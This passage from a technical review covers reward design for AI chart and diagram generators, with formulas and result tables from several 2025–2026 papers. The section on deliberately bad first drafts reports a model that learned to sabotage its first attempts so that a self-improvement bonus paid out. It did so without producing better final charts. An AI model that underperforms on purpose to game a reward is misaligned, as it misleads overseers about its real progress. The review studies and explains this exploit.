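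For charts, this reward penalizes a malformed letter more than a false number, although the false number is the more serious error. Suppose all five countries are present and the only fault is D's label, which reads 39 instead of 30. The chart has 12 words and numbers, not counting the axis, and replacing one of two digits gives a distance of 0.5. The wording score falls by 0.5/12, or 0.04, and the reward by 0.02. One malformed letter among the chart's 24 characters would lower the reward by about 0.11, roughly five times as much. Developers could fix this by requiring numbers to match exactly and giving them more weight.

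### A template for the bars

*ArtChart* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains an image model to draw decorative charts, in which the bars might be stacks of books. A plotting program draws the bars in grey, without text, and the image model uses this drawing as a template, so it doesn't have to learn how tall a bar for the value 45 should be.

Training has three stages. The first uses about 13,000 examples to teach a ControlNet, an extra network that steers an image model with a second picture, to follow the templates. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro drew the example charts, and the researchers rejected about 70 per cent of them for wrong shapes, wrong text or poor design.

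The second stage is reinforcement learning with rewards for text and its placement. The text reward is based on edit distance. For placement, a vision-language model checks each item's name and value:

placement reward = number of correct names and values / (2 × number of items).

The faulty wind-power chart would get 7/10, because D's value is wrong and E has neither a name nor a value. Unlike the text reward, this reward would also detect that the labels for B and C were swapped.

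For the third stage, the researchers train three specialist models, one each for text, placement and appearance. A single model then learns from all three. For each training request, it imitates the specialist in whatever the earlier pictures for that request did worst. The table gives scores out of 10:

| Version | Geometry | Text | Placement | Following instructions | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
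| Qwen-Image-2512 alone | 2.87 | 7.06 | 4.93 | 7.03 | 5.29 |
| With a general ControlNet | 7.48 | 8.05 | 5.17 | 7.83 | 5.08 |
| With the chart ControlNet | 8.06 | 8.39 | 7.39 | 9.11 | 5.20 |
| After reinforcement learning for text | 8.02 | 8.49 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 5.22 |
| After learning from the specialists | 8.00 | 8.45 | 7.67 | 9.25 | 5.36 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the template and supervised training on charts. Reinforcement learning for text then added only about 0.1 points for text and placement.

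The geometry score is also lenient. A vision-language model estimates the proportions of the bars with the text covered up, and 80 per cent of the score depends on the average error in those proportions. Average errors of up to 0.05 do not lower the score. If the wind-power chart had all five bars and C's bar was 20 per cent too tall, the average error would be about 0.02, so the chart would get full marks.

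Without a template, GPT Image 2 scored 8.35 for geometry on 200 of the requests, so the template brought an open model close to a leading commercial one. GPT Image 2 scored only 6.55 for text, apparently in part because it added unrequested words.

### Questions about a rendered diagram

Diagrams can have many correct layouts, so a reward based on similarity to one reference picture would penalise good alternatives. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniDiagram*, use questions instead. Their model writes code in one of three languages for drawing diagrams: LaTeX, Mermaid and PlantUML. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini writes questions for each request, all of which a correct diagram should answer with yes. During training, ordinary software draws the diagram from the code, and Qwen3-VL-32B answers the questions. The reward is

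*R* = 0.9 × average score on the questions + 0.1 × format,

where the format score is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 otherwise. Partly correct answers earn partial credit. If the code doesn't run, the question score is 0.

The table shows how the smaller of two models, with three billion parameters, performed when it drew diagrams from text. GPT-4.1 graded the results:

| Version | Code that ran (%) | Visual correctness | Meeting the request |
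|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6 | 17.9 | 22.8 |
| After supervised training | 86.5 | 64.0 | 81.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.3 | 70.8 | 85.0 |

Reinforcement learning gave this model a useful improvement, but the model with seven billion parameters gained only about a point on each measure. Reinforcement learning failed without supervised training first. Trained that way, the small model wrote everything in Mermaid, whichever language the request specified, and only 34 per cent of its code for text requests ran.

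When the task was to copy a diagram, reinforcement learning raised the small model's visual score from 69.5 to 72.2, while the similarity of its code to the original program fell from 54.1 to 51.6. Both can happen at once because different programs can draw the same picture.

For facts that the request leaves out, the reward depends on GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy. If the model got the direction of an arrow in the water cycle wrong, training would reward the wrong arrow.

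### Measuring what the code drew

A reward for plotting code can use the exact text, colours and shapes that the program draws, but it may still leave out the data. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a given chart. Its rule-based reward averages four scores, for chart type, text, colours and the arrangement of panels. None of these covers the values behind the bars, so a copy of the wind-power chart in which the label for C read 45 and the bar showed 54 could get full marks. The paper includes a chart with overlapping, partly unreadable text that got full marks because every word appeared in the code's output.

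They therefore added a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which compares the copy with the original for chart type, layout, text, data, style and clarity. The complete reward is

*R* = 0.1 × format + α × rules + β × judge, with α + β = 0.9.

They trained the model with different weights and tested it in two ways. One test applies the same kind of rules, and in the other GPT-4o scores the overall similarity:

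| Weight of rules | Weight of judge | Score by rules | Score by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

A weight of 0.1 for the judge was enough to raise GPT-4o's score by five points. When the judge supplied nearly the whole reward, the score for text, colours and other details fell by about six points compared with the mixed rewards. GPT-4o's score stayed about the same, so the loss would not have been visible from that score alone.

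Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChartEditor*, measure the shapes themselves. A program pairs the shapes in the new chart with those in the correct one. For each type of shape,

score = sum of the similarities of the pairs / number of shapes in the chart that has more of them.

The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, or 0 if the code doesn't run. For shapes such as bars, similarity is the area the two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. C's bar is 216 pixels tall instead of 180, so if its width and position are right, its similarity is 180/216, or 0.83. The bars for A, B and D score 1 each and E is missing, so the faulty wind-power chart scores (3 + 0.83)/5, or 0.77, for its bars. Adding E would raise this to 0.97.

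That last 0.03 can still have a large effect on training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts. If two of four attempts score 0.97 and the other two score 1, their advantages are −1 and +1. A small error in a bar is therefore a strong training signal when it is the only difference between attempts and the reward measures it.

Chen and colleagues report that their three-billion-parameter model edited charts better than several models with up to 34 billion parameters. Their own benchmark matches shapes in much the same way as the reward, which could favour their model. The method also needs a correct chart to compare with, so it works for charts drawn from known data but not for a request such as "make an infographic about wind power".

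### Deliberately bad first drafts

The clearest measured case of a model exploiting a reward comes from *MM-ReCoder*. Tang and colleagues wanted their model to look at its first chart and then improve it, so they offered a bonus whenever the second draft was better:

*R* = score of second draft + 0.1 if the second draft scores higher than the first.

Suppose that the model can draw a chart worth 0.84 at once. If it can't improve on this, its reward is 0.84. If it first submits a chart worth 0.20 and then the good one, it gets 0.94. The model learned to do just that:

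| | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts that ran (%) | 91.8 | 64.5 |
| Average score of first drafts | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| Average score of second drafts | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Charts that improved (%) | 3.4 | 87.5 |

The bonus greatly increased the share of charts that improved after the first draft, but the final charts were hardly any better. The model had learned to make its first drafts worse. It stopped doing this when the researchers also counted the first draft's score towards the reward, but it then repeated its first program unchanged in 56 per cent of cases.

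The successful method gave all the attempts in a group the same first draft and trained the model only on the second, so a bad first draft brought no advantage over the rest of the group. A further stage trained the model on both drafts, without a bonus, and the average final score in this experiment was 86.0. The model's ability to correct its work remained modest. In the finished system, a second draft improved 7.3 per cent of the charts that had already run and made 4.5 per cent worse.

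### Accuracy and appearance

This exploit involved a model that writes code, and the evidence is less direct for models that produce pixels. Huang and colleagues report that pushing hard for correct text tends to produce stiff, plain charts. The appearance score doesn't show this, as it rose slightly, from 5.20 to 5.22, after reinforcement learning for text. But the score for following instructions fell from 9.11 to 8.51. That score covers the theme, colours and decoration, so we would expect it to fall if the model drew plainer charts to make the text easier to read.

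The specialist for appearance had the highest appearance score of all, 5.43, but it scored slightly lower for text and placement than the model did before any reinforcement learning. Training with a weighted mixture of all three rewards gave 8.38 for text, 7.51 for placement and 5.30 for appearance. The model that learned from the specialists scored higher on all three, with 8.45, 7.67 and 5.36. These gaps are small, and the researchers used a single random seed, so another run might change them.

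Zhu and colleagues also found that rewarding text alone made pictures less attractive, so they added two rewards for appearance. The text was still much better than before training, with Qwen-Image's wording score on English requests rising from 0.72 to 0.88. Their tables for this experiment contain only text scores, so they don't show how far the appearance recovered.

Decoration can also distort the data. In one of the *ArtChart* examples, the bars are different kinds of bread, and the baguette stands for a small value. Several commercial models still drew it long, because baguettes are long. Ten people ranked the results of four systems. They preferred ArtChart's charts for geometry, text, placement and appearance, but found the charts from the general ControlNet, which had less decoration, easier to read.

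### Training the readers

A better chart reader can also be a better grader, so training readers may indirectly help the models that draw. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chart-RL*, trained a small vision-language model to answer questions about charts that have a single numerical answer. It earned 1 point if its answer was within a set tolerance and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for the right format. A program can check such answers, so no judge is needed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of questions:

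| Training on 448 difficult charts | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Supervised, with GPT-4o's reasoning | 39.1 | 40.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 40.6 |

Reinforcement learning did best, but on ChartInsights it was almost level with supervised training on examples that included the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that training on ten difficult charts worked better than training on more than 6,000 simple ones, where the model had to give a single value.

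An accuracy of 41 per cent is too low for a grader, although many of these questions require several steps and the ones a grader has to answer are often simpler. The method is more useful for improving a stronger model. A future grader should also train on faulty charts, so that it doesn't learn to fill in what is missing.

### Charts unlike the training examples

Training with rewards may teach a model to draw certain types of chart well without improving its drawing in general. ArtChart trained on vertical bars, horizontal bars, areas and pies, and its benchmark covers the same four types. Even among these, its geometry score ranged from 8.79 for vertical bars to 6.82 for pies. Grouped bars, scatter plots and charts with several series remain untested.

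OmniDiagram improved on outside tests. On Mermaid diagrams from VisPlotBench, reinforcement learning raised the small model's visual score from 45.8 to 49.4, but its score for meeting the request rose only from 64.3 to 64.5. On two outside collections of charts, GPT-4o rated MM-ReCoder's copies higher than those of the model MM-ReCoder started from.

Transferring a skill to a related task can be harder. *REChart* (2026) compares several models on copying a chart without changing it. ChartEditor, which was trained mainly to edit charts, scored 54.5, while ChartCoder, which was built for copying, scored 73.3. ChartEditor is also smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

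One test in Chart-RL examines how models handle unfamiliar designs by showing them the same data in different styles. Reinforcement learning gave better results than ordinary supervised training in 18 of 25 categories, including charts with hatching or a legend in an unusual place. It did worse in two categories, logarithmic axes and changes of scale. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a model that has learned to treat height as proportional to value will misread the chart.

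To test whether training carries over to a new chart type, developers could leave pie charts out of the training data, then check whether the model draws slices with more accurate angles than it did before training. An improvement would suggest that the model had learned to turn values into shapes, not only what good bar charts look like.
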